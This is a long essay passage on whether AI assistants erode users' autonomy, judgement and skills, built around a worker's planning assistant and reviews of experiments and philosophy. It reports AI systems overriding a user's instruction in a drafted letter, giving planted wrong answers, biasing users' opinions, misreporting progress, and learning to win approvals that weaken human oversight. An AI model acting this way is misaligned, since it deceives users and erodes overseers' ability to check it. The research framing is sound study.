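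Some of the 45 may have noticed the switch. Afterwards, 34 of them said they now preferred a suspension, and only 11 still wanted to cancel. Reading the letter may have persuaded some of them, since 26 of the 60 people with the obedient assistant also came to prefer a suspension. Yang asked about this only after the letters had gone, so the experiment can't show who noticed. Participants also had no real money at stake and couldn't edit the letter themselves. Because the assistant followed a script, the 75% measures how people react to a substitution, not how often one happens.

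This experiment comes closer than most to a plan whose goal the assistant chose, because the letter carried out a decision the user hadn't made. But the participants had chosen to cancel just before the letter arrived and could compare it with their own instruction, which Ruth couldn't do with the hospital introductions.

A substituted decision can also mislead the person who receives it. Suppose Ruth decides in December to drop a client who always pays late. Since September, the assistant has sent him patient reminders in her name. She asks it for a letter ending the contract, but it drafts an offer to pause deliveries "while we find a solution together". The draft is polite, and she would have written something similar in October. If she approves it, the client will reasonably believe she wants to keep him.

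## Do judgement, skill and goals change after long use?

Yang's participants worked with their assistant on a single letter, and the other experiments described so far lasted a few hours at most. Ruth may use her assistant for years. In that time she could become worse at judging its proposals, lose the skill of planning a week herself, or come to want different things. Each of these changes could happen without the others, and researchers have studied them in different ways.

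Randomised experiments are the best way to show that AI caused a change, but the available ones cover a single session. Before-and-after comparisons can cover months of ordinary work, though anything else that changed in those months might explain the result. Surveys record only what people notice about themselves. Theories about what happens over years still need testing.

| Possible change | Strongest evidence so far | Length of AI use studied |
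|---|---|---|
| Judgement gets worse | Randomised experiments | One session |
| An existing skill fades | Before-and-after comparisons, with conflicting results | Months |
| People learn a new skill less well | A randomised experiment | About half an hour |
| Goals change | Theory, and randomised experiments on opinions | One session |

### Accepting a wrong answer

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands part of a problem, such as the arithmetic, to a tool and keeps thinking about the rest.

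They tested the idea with seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could ask a chatbot for help whenever they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

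People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles and adopted 79.8% of the wrong answers it gave them. They were also more confident than the people working alone, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

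The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the same wrong answer without it. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure, but it includes puzzles on which people never consulted the chatbot. If the chatbot affected accuracy only when people consulted it, its wrong answers lowered accuracy on those puzzles by about 27 percentage points.

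Shaw and Nave count every wrong answer people adopt from the AI as surrender, even when they thought hard and found the explanation convincing, or had already made the same mistake themselves. In the Berlin life-support experiment, 11 students opened all the readings they needed and still followed the wrong diagnosis, so a wrong answer alone doesn't show that somebody stopped thinking.

In another experiment, with 450 people online, about half earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without rewards or feedback. However, they also did much better on a puzzle they had to solve without the chatbot. When the chatbot was wrong, their accuracy was about 19 percentage points below that unaided level, compared with about 12 points in the other group.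 Rewards and feedback therefore made people better at the puzzles, but there is no sign that they made wrong advice less harmful.

Ruth doesn't get feedback like this. She will find out in March whether the bakery renews, but not whether it would have renewed at the full price.

In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who trusted AI more followed more of its wrong answers, and in the first experiment people who scored higher on a short reasoning test followed fewer. These are differences between people, and each person took part only once. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that the experiments therefore can't show whether someone defers to AI more after months of use or learns when to be suspicious.

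Good judgement also includes recognising when one doesn't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people admitted this less readily when they had AI advice, even if the advice was wrong and they had a financial reason to be accurate. The study used questions that the AI almost always got wrong, so the effect may differ with a mostly reliable assistant. Still, if Ruth had no draft offer in front of her and didn't know what the bakery wanted, she might phone and ask.

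### What people say about their own thinking

For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers, people who mainly handle information in their jobs, about 936 occasions when they had used generative AI for real work. People reported less critical thinking the more confidence they had in the AI for a task, while those with more confidence in their own ability reported more. Many also said their work took less mental effort with AI.

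Shen and Tamkin (2026) note in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* that surveys like this are observational and may not capture what AI causes. The type of task could explain the pattern. For example, putting a list in alphabetical order needs little critical thought, and people have good reason to trust AI with it, so confidence and low effort would go together even if AI had no effect on thinking. Lee and colleagues also surveyed people only once, so their results can't show a decline.

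Surveys may also miss a change. The software engineering students in *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) had given up judging what the AI was doing, but their answers to fixed survey questions didn't show it. The researchers learned of it only when students wrote in their own words or talked in focus groups. Some students described deadlines they couldn't control and an AI they felt knew more than they did. The researchers think these pressures helped make the work feel hollow. The students had noticed the change in themselves, though their accounts depend on memory.

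### Do doctors lose a skill they already have?

Colonoscopy offers a more objective test than a survey. Doctors performing a colonoscopy look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and hospitals track the share of examinations in which they find at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to mark suspected growths on the screen. The centres used the AI on some days and not on others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

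Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 earlier examinations and in 22.4% of the 648 later ones, a drop of six percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Differences between the patients could partly explain the drop, because they weren't randomly assigned to the two periods. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, also mentions the season and trends over time as possible causes. The later patients were slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely, but more of them were men, which makes adenomas more likely. The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. They couldn't fully adjust for why patients had come, because they didn't know the reason in 37% of cases.

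According to The Hospitalist, the researchers were surprised that the drop was larger in centres that started with higher detection rates. This could be because the best doctors had the most skill to lose, or because those centres had an unusually good three months and then returned to normal.

In a letter under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed a more favourable interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably handles part of a task, doctors practise that part less and pay more attention to others, such as making sure they have seen the whole bowel lining. They consider this harmful only if hospitals don't preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. Skill reallocation would explain the drop, but doctors still found fewer adenomas on days without AI. In reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues wrote that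 they had designed the study to generate hypotheses.

A Norwegian trial reached a different result. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres, so the Polish and Norwegian percentages aren't directly comparable.

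| Doctors | Before AI | Using AI | Without AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | Not part of the comparison | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjustment for differences between patients, their results without it were about the same as at the start. Among the experienced doctors, three found polyps less often at the end than at the beginning and three more often.

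The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the loss may disappear after doctors stop using AI. They mention an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes travelled less across the screen when AI was marking polyps. A doctor might keep that habit on a day without AI, then lose it after a few weeks without AI.

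But the Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a lasting loss. Its margin of error allows for a drop of about five points among the experienced doctors, almost as large as the Polish one. The inexperienced doctors were also gaining practice throughout the trial, which could hide some harm the AI did to their skills. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (2025), Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues found that AI-assisted training improved doctors' later examinations, but they studied only six doctors.

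Ruth is closer to the Polish doctors, since she uses her assistant every week and plans alone only when it is offline. If her skill changes as theirs did, she would do worse on that Monday than she would have done last year, but might recover if she started writing her own list again. However, spotting polyps is a visual skill, while deciding which clients need attention depends much more on what she has learned about them. Writing her own list again would not give her what she would have learned from phone conversations she never had.

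### Learning to code with AI

A new colleague of Ruth's who starts work with an AI assistant has no old planning habits to lose. Shen and Tamkin tested how AI affects people at this stage. They recruited 52 programmers who regularly used Python but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several processes at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half were allowed to use an AI assistant that could write the full solution. All the participants then took a quiz without AI.

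The programmers who had used AI scored an average of 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about two grades. They weren't significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and probably learned from having to fix them alone.

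Scores varied widely with how people used the assistant. Four people asked it for the code and pasted in the answer. They finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39%. Two others also had it write the code but then asked questions until they understood it, which took them 24 minutes in total, and they scored 86%. Seven asked only about concepts, wrote the code themselves and scored 65%. These groups are very small. The participants also chose their own approach, so those who asked good questions may have been better programmers or more curious.

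Four of the people who used AI to find and fix errors repeatedly asked it to check or repair their code. They scored only 24% and were the slowest. Working with an assistant for longer therefore doesn't guarantee learning more. Ruth's colleague might have the assistant rewrite his plan every Monday and still not learn how to choose the clients.

Engineer's Codex, a software newsletter, cautions that the study's design limits how widely the result applies. Shen and Tamkin told participants to work as fast as possible and paid them a flat fee, so they had little reason to learn a library they might never use again. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what anyone remembered a month later. Programmers may also not need to know Trio if AI always writes their code, although they would still need some of this knowledge to check its work.

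Shen and Tamkin used a chat assistant built on GPT-4o, now an old model. They expect people to learn even less from an agent, because they wouldn't need to think about what to ask. This prediction fits the two approaches in which people asked for the code. Ruth's colleague would be in a similar position if he received a finished plan without having to describe what he wanted.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that school students with generative AI spent less time on maths problems and retained less knowledge. The paper contrasts this with calculators, which made students more efficient without the same loss. It attributes the difference to cognitive surrender, but infers this from the pattern of results, since nobody observed the students' reasoning.

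None of this measures whether people lose the ability to plan, or never acquire it. As of 2026, no study appears to have followed professionals for months while an assistant planned their work, then tested their planning without it. Such a study would be harder to run than one on colonoscopy because there is no simple count of the calls Ruth should have made.

### Opinions are not ambitions

For goals, the closest experiments are about opinions. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others received suggestions from a language model set up to favour one side. People with the biased assistant argued its side more often, and their stated views in a survey afterwards were also closer to that side.

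*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar shift in two experiments with 2,582 people. Most participants didn't notice the bias, and warning people about it didn't reduce the effect.

The researchers assigned the assistants at random, so this is good evidence that a writing assistant can change what people say they think, at least for a few minutes. It is weak evidence that Ruth's ambitions would change. An opinion about social media is easy to revise, whereas a move into medical packaging would affect her income, her friends at work and her idea of what she is good at. The participants also wrote a text arguing for a position, which can itself persuade the writer, while Ruth would only have to approve a few introductions.

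However, a plan can affect Ruth in ways that a suggested sentence can't. If she approves the introductions, she will meet people in hospitals, learn about their problems and perhaps receive an offer. Those experiences could change her ambition even if the assistant's wording never persuaded her. Such a change would take months, so the writing experiments, which ended after one session, could not have detected it.

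Yang's investment experiment comes a little closer to showing a change in goals. Most people who sent the letter suspending their investment, instead of cancelling it, said afterwards that they preferred a suspension. But people who already liked the idea of suspending were also more likely to send that letter, so the result doesn't show that sending it changed what they wanted.

*The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) proposes a theory of longer-term effects in which each use of AI transfers a little of a person's independence to it. Beyond some threshold, the person would find it hard to take a task back because they had lost practice and confidence. In a final stage, called preference inversion, people would no longer experience their dependence as a problem and would come to prefer it.

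One objection is that critics have said similar things about every new tool. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, for example, Socrates warns that writing will make people forgetful. Margondai and colleagues reply that writing and calculators each took over one limited function, whereas AI can take over judgement. They add that companies often design AI to maximise its use, and that an assistant which remembers its user keeps improving its model of that person. The last point matters most for Ruth's goals, because her assistant recorded a preference for large accounts and then planned her week around it, which a notebook could not have done.

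Their theory remains untested, and they call the evidence for it "convergent rather than conclusive". Preference inversion would also be hard to recognise. Suppose Ruth says next year that she would hate to go back to writing her own list. She might say so because she no longer trusts herself to do it, or because writing lists was dull and the assistant does it well.

### The argument that oversight wears itself out

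Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who supervise AI agents lose skill and attention, which they summarise as "Oversight degrades the overseer." Their argument starts from what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the machine most needs correcting.

Developers often use people's approvals and ratings to train or evaluate their systems, which can create a feedback loop. A tired or unpractised reviewer approves fluent plans quickly, and if a developer counts those approvals as successes, training will favour plans that are easy to skim and sound confident. Such plans are even harder to check properly, so the next round of approvals is a less reliable measure of their quality. This can happen without anyone intending it, as long as approvals don't reliably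 reflect quality and developers keep rewarding them.

This position paper presents the loop as a possibility that nobody has yet observed from start to finish. Some steps have support. For example, Anthropic's testers rejected fewer dangerous commands late in a session, but this shows fatigue within hours rather than a lasting loss of skill. The colonoscopy studies have conflicting results on whether skills fade. On the training step, Sharma and colleagues found that selecting answers with a preference model barely changed how often those answers were disempowering, which suggests that the loop may be weaker than Mitchell and colleagues fear.

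A smaller version of the loop could happen without training. By the checking-cost calculation, a check is worth less to Ruth if she is less likely to find a flaw. If lack of practice makes her worse at finding flaws, she has less reason to check, and so gets even less practice.

Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions. That difference is real. They also argue that agents are improving too quickly for people to keep up, which is plausible but needs evidence about how fast people adapt, and the paper provides none. Experienced users of Claude Code interrupt it more often than new users do, which may be a sign of adaptation.

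Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that better training will make agents so reliable that human oversight becomes unnecessary. They argue that developers can't establish this from the approvals of people who have stopped checking, and would need an independent measure of how good the oversight was. For example, Ruth's assistant might learn to write shorter Monday summaries because she approves those sooner, and she would probably think it had improved.

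## Is anything lost if the assistant's plans are good?

Suppose Ruth's assistant has improved. In January she told it that she cares about the small family firms, and it put them back in the plan. By the following December she has kept all forty accounts for the first time, and she gets home by half past five. She still presses the large button every Monday without checking anything. If these plans are better than the ones she would have written, it isn't obvious that she has lost anything worth keeping.

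### The case for letting the assistant decide

Executives have long worked this way. A chief executive with good staff may approve a travel schedule, a hiring plan and a speech before lunch without having proposed any of them, and few people would say she had lost control of her life. The philosopher Mikhail Valdman defended handing over much more in *Outsourcing Self-Government* (2010), arguing that letting a reliable agent make one's choices need not be bad. Ruth would have good reason to object to a life run on somebody else's values, but that objection doesn't apply to an agent that follows her own values more skilfully than she can.

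The agent doesn't even have to share all her values. People sensibly hire financial advisers who charge fees they would rather not pay, and see doctors who spend less time on their case than they would like. As *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) points out, the expert's skill can outweigh the difference in values. For one week of Ruth's work, let g be what the assistant's skill adds, t the value of the time it saves her, and m what she loses because its priorities differ from hers. She comes out ahead if

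g + t > m

Ruth gains $175 if better-timed renewals bring in $200, the assistant saves her an hour worth $75, and its remaining bias towards large contracts costs her $100. She can't know m exactly, so she should be more careful where it might be large. But the formula has no term for the value of making the choice herself, and anyone who thinks she loses something even when m is zero has to explain what she loses.

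A defender of delegation can add that people often choose badly on their own. Cosmos Institute's *Live by the Claude, Die by the Claude* gives several arguments of this kind, including that people respond more to a single identifiable victim than to statistics. Ruth made a minor mistake of this kind when she spent her weeks on whichever client complained loudest.

One reply is that choosing may have a value of its own, since people are reluctant to let others make their important choices, even others who they believe would choose better. *Our unwillingness to delegate our important choices to others* considers this argument, using the case of a patient who has to decide about a complicated operation. It also mentions the possible objection that making one's own choices might always improve one's wellbeing, in which case nobody gives up wellbeing in order to choose. Reluctance to delegate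 a decision about surgery is weak evidence about decisions as minor as when to make a phone call, because most people would happily let someone else decide whether to ring the bakery on Tuesday or Wednesday.

The comparison with executives is also limited, because a chief executive has usually chosen the company's direction before her staff make plans. Ruth did this when she set the goal of keeping forty accounts, but she had not decided to pursue hospital groups before the assistant proposed introductions to them.

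### Would she stand behind the plan?

Whether Ruth's plans are still her own depends on what makes a plan someone's own. John Christman's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, divides the usual conditions for autonomy into competence, which includes the ability to reason and control oneself, and authenticity, which means acting on desires and values that are one's own. Ruth is clearly competent, so the dispute is about authenticity.

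Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin gave the most influential account of autonomy as endorsement. Frankfurt observed that people have desires about their desires. Ruth may want to answer an angry client first and also wish that anger didn't move her so much. On the endorsement view, a desire is her own if she identifies with it on reflection. Frankfurt was writing about free will, but later philosophers adopted his account as a model of autonomy, according to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*.

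By this standard, the plans that dropped the family firms were not Ruth's own, because she would have rejected the priority behind them. The corrected plans express her priorities, and she would say so if anyone asked. If that is enough to make them hers, she loses nothing by approving plans passively as long as they are good.

But Ruth *would* endorse the plans, which is different from actually endorsing them. Frankfurt seems to have thought that the difference matters. In a passage quoted in lecture notes from Pomona College, he writes that a person can feel a lack of freedom when they realise that the match between their will and the will they want is "only a happy chance". Ruth is in a similar position if the plans fit her values only because the assistant happens to guess well. But she corrected the assistant in January, so the fit is partly her own doing.

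The view also has trouble with cases where the assistant influences how a person reflects. After a year of reading that she prefers large accounts, Ruth might sincerely endorse that preference. To find out whether the endorsement is really hers, she would have to judge it by some higher standard, which the assistant might have influenced too, and so on. Philosophers call this the regress objection.

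Dworkin later stopped requiring people to identify with their desires, partly in response to objections about what that means. He asked instead, among other things, whether they have the capacity to ask if they identify with them. This standard is easier for Ruth to meet. She stays autonomous through months of unread plans if she could stop on any Monday and ask whether these are still her priorities.

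### Does it matter how she came to want it?

According to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Christman holds that a person acts autonomously on a desire only if she would not reject it after reflecting on how she came to have it.

Suppose Ruth approves the hospital introductions, takes a job in medical packaging and endorses her new career without reservation. Then she learns that it began when the assistant treated three quick approvals as a sign of interest. She might laugh, since plenty of people owe their careers to a chance remark. She would probably react differently if she learned that the assistant's maker had taken a fee from the hospital groups. On the endorsement view the career is hers in either case, but on Christman's view it may not be hers if the maker took a fee.

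We can't object to a desire just because it came from outside. John Danaher, in *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants* (2018), notes that nobody creates their own preferences from nothing, and that for centuries the Church restricted what ordinary Europeans could choose. Christman's test allows for such influences, excluding only those Ruth herself would reject.

However, the test is harder to use than it looks, because Ruth has to know where the ambition came from, and experiments on choice blindness suggest that people readily give reasons they never had. According to the encyclopedia, looking at history also may not avoid the problems of the endorsement view, since the assistant could have influenced the judgement she uses to examine the past.

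Some philosophers, including Marina Oshana, think autonomy requires more than the right kind of reflection. On their view, people whose plans depend too heavily on others are not autonomous, even if they freely chose to live that way. Ruth would then lose autonomy if she could no longer take back her planning, even if she were happy with the arrangement. Critics object that this view counts only approved ways of life as autonomous, and would exclude a monk who freely promises obedience.

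### Planning as part of running a life

If Ruth accepts the right plans for acceptable reasons, neither the endorsement view nor the historical view explains why it might matter that she no longer *makes* them. Michael Bratman's *Rational Planning Agency* (2017) comes closer by describing what partial plans do for people. A plan settles a question about the future, creates the problem of how to carry it out, and rules out options that don't fit.

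Last year, for example, Ruth might have decided to visit struggling clients on Thursdays. She would have had to find the time, turn down a Thursday training course and tell her manager why. The decision would still have been shaping her week in June. Bratman's *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000) connects such lasting decisions with people's understanding of themselves as agents who persist over time and begin, develop and complete projects. Now that the assistant plans each week, Ruth still does the visits, but nothing she decides in one week has to shape the next.

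This doesn't mean Ruth must write every plan herself. A violinist doesn't choose the orchestra's programme, yet she practises for it, arranges childcare around it and cares how it turns out. Ruth can adopt the assistant's plan in the same way. On this account, she would lose the work of fitting her commitments together, but only if she just approved each plan and waited for the next.

People also learn from that work when a goal needs to change. In *Whose Ally Is Your Agent* (2026), Schrage treats human agency as the capacity to revise one's commitments rather than simply act on them. He contrasts the "strategic self" that set the quarter's priorities with the "exhausted self" that wanted an empty queue. Ruth asked the assistant to keep forty accounts, so it has kept forty. If she had planned the weeks herself, she might have noticed in April that three accounts took up a fifth of her time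 and paid late, and decided that thirty-seven was a better goal. The assistant's plans were good by the standard she set in September, but following them gave her little reason to reconsider it.

The table sets out how the three views apply to Ruth.

| Case | Endorsement view | Historical view | Planning view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans that dropped the family firms | Not hers, because she rejects the priority | Not hers, because she would reject how it arose | Not hers, if she had meant to keep calling them |
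| The corrected plans, approved unread | Hers, if it is enough that she would endorse them | Hers, since she corrected the priority herself | Only partly hers, because the assistant fits everything together |
| A career in medical packaging that she loves | Hers | Depends on how she feels about its origin | Hers, once she makes her own plans around it |

The plans that dropped the family firms are bad on all three views, but they weren't good by Ruth's standards anyway. The views differ when she is satisfied with the result. The planning view is stricter than the others about a good week that she merely approved, but it can be more lenient than the historical view about a career that the assistant suggested. The experiments can't settle the career case because none of them follow people who took up an ambition that an assistant had chosen.

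### Which parts of the work are worth keeping

Danaher is less worried about assistants than many critics. He starts from the mathematician Alfred North Whitehead's 1911 claim that civilisation advances as people learn to do more without thinking, because thought is scarce and should be saved for decisive moments. Nicholas Carr, a critic of automation, replies that people who stop thinking about small things become worse at thinking about large ones. He cites an experiment with a logic puzzle in which software showed some people the permissible moves. Those people were faster at first, but people without the prompts later made fewer wrong moves and remembered the solution better eight months afterwards.

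Danaher accepts that skills fade but denies that this is always a loss. His bank began to sort his spending and suggest a budget, tasks he had always hated and failed at. He now pays less attention to his daily spending and saves more money. Sharma and colleagues similarly argue that someone who has GPS isn't disempowered merely because they can no longer steer by the stars.

Danaher's distinction between two values of thinking suggests what the formula might be missing. Thinking is instrumentally valuable when it leads to something else, such as a renewed contract, and intrinsically valuable when a person finds it worth doing for its own sake. An assistant can provide the first kind of value but not the second. If Ruth finds scheduling tedious, she loses nothing by handing it over. But if working out what a worried client needs is the part of her job she loves, she loses something even when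 the assistant works it out correctly. He therefore advises against using AI for an intrinsically valuable task if the loss of skill would be widespread and the benefit slight.

Danaher also tests assistants against the philosopher Joseph Raz's three conditions for autonomy. People need reasons they can understand, an adequate range of worthwhile options, and freedom from coercion and manipulation. Ruth may not know why the assistant chose Tuesday for the bakery, but she knows why she relies on the assistant, and Danaher thinks this can be enough unless her deference has become automatic. An assistant can help with the second condition by filtering out poor options when there are too many to consider.

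Danaher is more concerned about the risk of manipulation. A company that builds an assistant has its own interests, and its software can keep adjusting what it offers as it learns what a person accepts. He advises people to avoid an assistant if they can handle their options alone and object to the company's motives. If they object to the motives but have too many options to handle alone, they have to weigh that objection against their need for help.

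Danaher thinks people can protect themselves partly because they are the best judges of whether a choice has made them happy. That is less reassuring for Ruth than for someone choosing a film, because she can tell that she is content with the week she had, but not whether she would have preferred a week the assistant never proposed. Danaher was also writing about private life and deliberately left commercial uses aside. When Ruth's assistant favours large contracts, it may be properly serving her employer, even if it isn't serving her.

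### The Whispering Earring

In these examples, a critic can always suspect that the assistant will eventually make a mistake. A short story in Scott Alexander's *Clarity didn't work, trying mysterianism* (2012) rules this out. A magic earring whispers advice that is always better than what the wearer would have thought of, and it serves only the wearer's own happiness. Its first advice is always to take it off. If the wearer ignores this, it advises on major decisions, then on smaller ones such as breakfast, and finally on individual muscle movements. The records of 274 wearers include no case of anyone regretting advice they followed. Most became rich and much loved, with large, happy families. When they died, priests found that the parts of their brains used for thinking had wasted away.

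Read as an argument, the story describes a life in which m is zero and g is enormous. A reader who still wouldn't wear the earring must care about something besides results. The wearers apparently endorse their lives, so on a simple endorsement view there is little wrong with them. On the planning view, the wearers have lost almost everything, because they no longer settle any question for themselves.

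Some readers weren't convinced. One wrote that she might not care who was living such a life, since somebody was. Alexander asked her whether she would swallow a worm that ate her brain, took over her goals and then lived her life better than she could. His question makes the objection vivid, but he assumes that the wearer is gone, which is the point in dispute.

Another reader complained that the wasted brain makes the choice too easy, and imagined glasses that make good choices look attractive and bad ones dull. A dial sets their strength, and the wearer still chooses at every setting. This is closer to Ruth's position, because no single turn of the dial looks like giving anything up.

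Other readers compared the earring to a jewel in Greg Egan's science fiction, which learns to copy a person's brain exactly and then replaces it. If the jewel preserves the person, perhaps the earring does too. One commenter on *contra the usual interpretation of the whispering earring* replied that the jewel makes the decisions the person would have made, whereas the earring makes better ones. An assistant that planned exactly as Ruth would might be a kind of extension of her, but the reason to use an assistant is that it plans better than she would.

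The most useful reply came from an anonymous reader who asked what happens if someone's goal includes doing the thinking. A person who wants to solve a sudoku, for example, doesn't want to be given the answer. This fits Danaher's distinction and explains much of the story's force, since most people have some goals like this. On this view, the story doesn't show that every decision is worth making oneself. Ruth hands over part of her job, keeps her evenings, and can plan other projects on her own.

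### People who feel more capable with AI

People who use AI every day often say it gives them more control over their lives. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports on 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore, studied between April and July 2025. Participants recorded video diaries of their AI use, and researchers interviewed them for about two hours in their homes and offices. Participants reported a stronger sense of agency more often than any other experience.

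This feeling mattered more to them than mistakes did. Rhonda, a business owner, asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting, so she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it because she felt AI had raised her from 60% of her potential to more than 80%, partly by helping her recognise and leave a religious cult.

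People whose lives were unpredictable tended to report the largest gains. Angela, who had several jobs and little support from friends or family, credited AI with helping her leave her partner and get an abusive manager fired. These gains support Valdman's side in a way that is easy to miss when the example is an executive with a large staff. Danaher cites research suggesting that a shortage of money or time reduces people's capacity to think, so help with ordinary decisions could leave them freer to deal with their main problem.

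Participants who were less sure of their judgement and values deferred to the AI more often. Lila got stuck revising work emails because she believed ChatGPT always wrote better than she could. Isaac, who had long felt in control of his life, used AI often but noticed no change in his agency. If this pattern holds more widely, the people most inclined to approve an assistant's plan are also the least able to say whether it fits their values.

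People can feel more capable without being so, and Beacock and colleagues warn that some of the gains may be illusory or may weaken people's abilities later. Travis was relieved to have help with data analysis but worried that he was "getting dumb" when he had to stop himself asking a chatbot for a simple sum. The study can't show what AI caused. Its participants were also early adopters using chatbots that mostly answered requests, so we can't tell from the interviews whether Ruth would feel just as capable with her AI-initiated plans.

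### When a person's involvement makes the result worse

The argument so far is based on the assumption that Ruth could take part in planning without making the plans worse. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, casts doubt on this. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

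The effect of combining people and AI depended on which performed better alone. When the AI did, adding a person lowered its performance by 0.54 standard deviations. When people did, adding the AI raised their performance by 0.46 standard deviations. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time and people 55%, but together they reached 69%. In another, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

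Later work with doctors is more encouraging about collaboration but doesn't show that people improve on a stronger AI. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett and colleagues had doctors and an AI form separate diagnoses, then gave the doctors a comparison of the two. The doctors averaged 82% or 85%, depending on who went first, compared with 75% for doctors using conventional resources. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not statistically significantly different from the combined scores. Programmers and office workers may face the same problem with plans, since participants in the study by He and colleagues often made good plans worse when they edited them.

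If Ruth's assistant is better than she is at timing renewals, she could get worse results by reading every item and changing a few than by pressing the large button. As the assistant improves, she gives up more by deciding for herself. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) describes this as a catch-22, in which people either let AI decide for the sake of a better life or keep their freedom and end up increasingly worse off.

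But these experiments scored people on tasks with an agreed measure of success, such as whether a review was fake. No such measure exists for how much Ruth owes a firm that stayed with her through a bad year. She can also add more when she knows something the records don't contain, such as that the purchasing manager sounded flat on the phone. Vaccaro and colleagues found hints of a gain in tasks where people created something, but those tasks accounted for only about a tenth of the results.

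### When each side is right

Valdman's side has the better case for tasks like the renewal reminders. Ruth chose the goal, the assistant is better than she is at watching dates, and she would accept the way it ranks the contracts if she saw it. She takes no pleasure in the work, and she could take it back or change the goal. Under those conditions, she loses nothing of value by approving the plan passively, and she can spend the hour on something she cares about more.

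The case weakens when those conditions don't hold. If Ruth doesn't know what the assistant is optimising for, she has no basis for calling its plan good by her own standards. A note to Gareth is valuable partly because Ruth thought of him, so a better note from the assistant wouldn't be a substitute. Deciding which clients to keep, or how much of her week to spend on work, is partly how she finds out what she wants, so the assistant can't get the answer right before she has one.

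The same is true of medical packaging. Ruth had no standard for a good career in that field until the assistant suggested one, so whether the plan is good can't be the first question. She may come to love the work and make it her own. But when she approves the first introductions without thinking, she can't yet justify her approval by saying that the assistant knows what she wants.

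## How can a loss of autonomy be measured?

Autonomy is hard to measure directly because it depends on what a person values and whether her actions follow from those values. Employers and researchers can more easily measure who starts the work, whether the person notices a bad proposal, how well she manages alone and how free she feels. One of these can rise while another falls, so any single number is likely to mislead. Most of the measures also leave out where the person's goal came from, so they would not detect a problem if Ruth competently carried out a career plan that her assistant had chosen.

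### Who starts the work

The simplest measure is the initiative share, the fraction of a person's actions that she, not the assistant, first proposed:

initiative share = actions she first proposed / all actions taken

Suppose Ruth takes twenty actions a week, such as calls, emails and visits, and her company's software records who proposed each one.

| Week | Ruth proposed | Assistant proposed | Initiative share | Approval rate |
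|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 6 | 70% | 100% |
| 4 | 11 | 9 | 55% | 100% |
| 8 | 8 | 12 | 40% | 100% |
| 12 | 4 | 16 | 20% | 100% |

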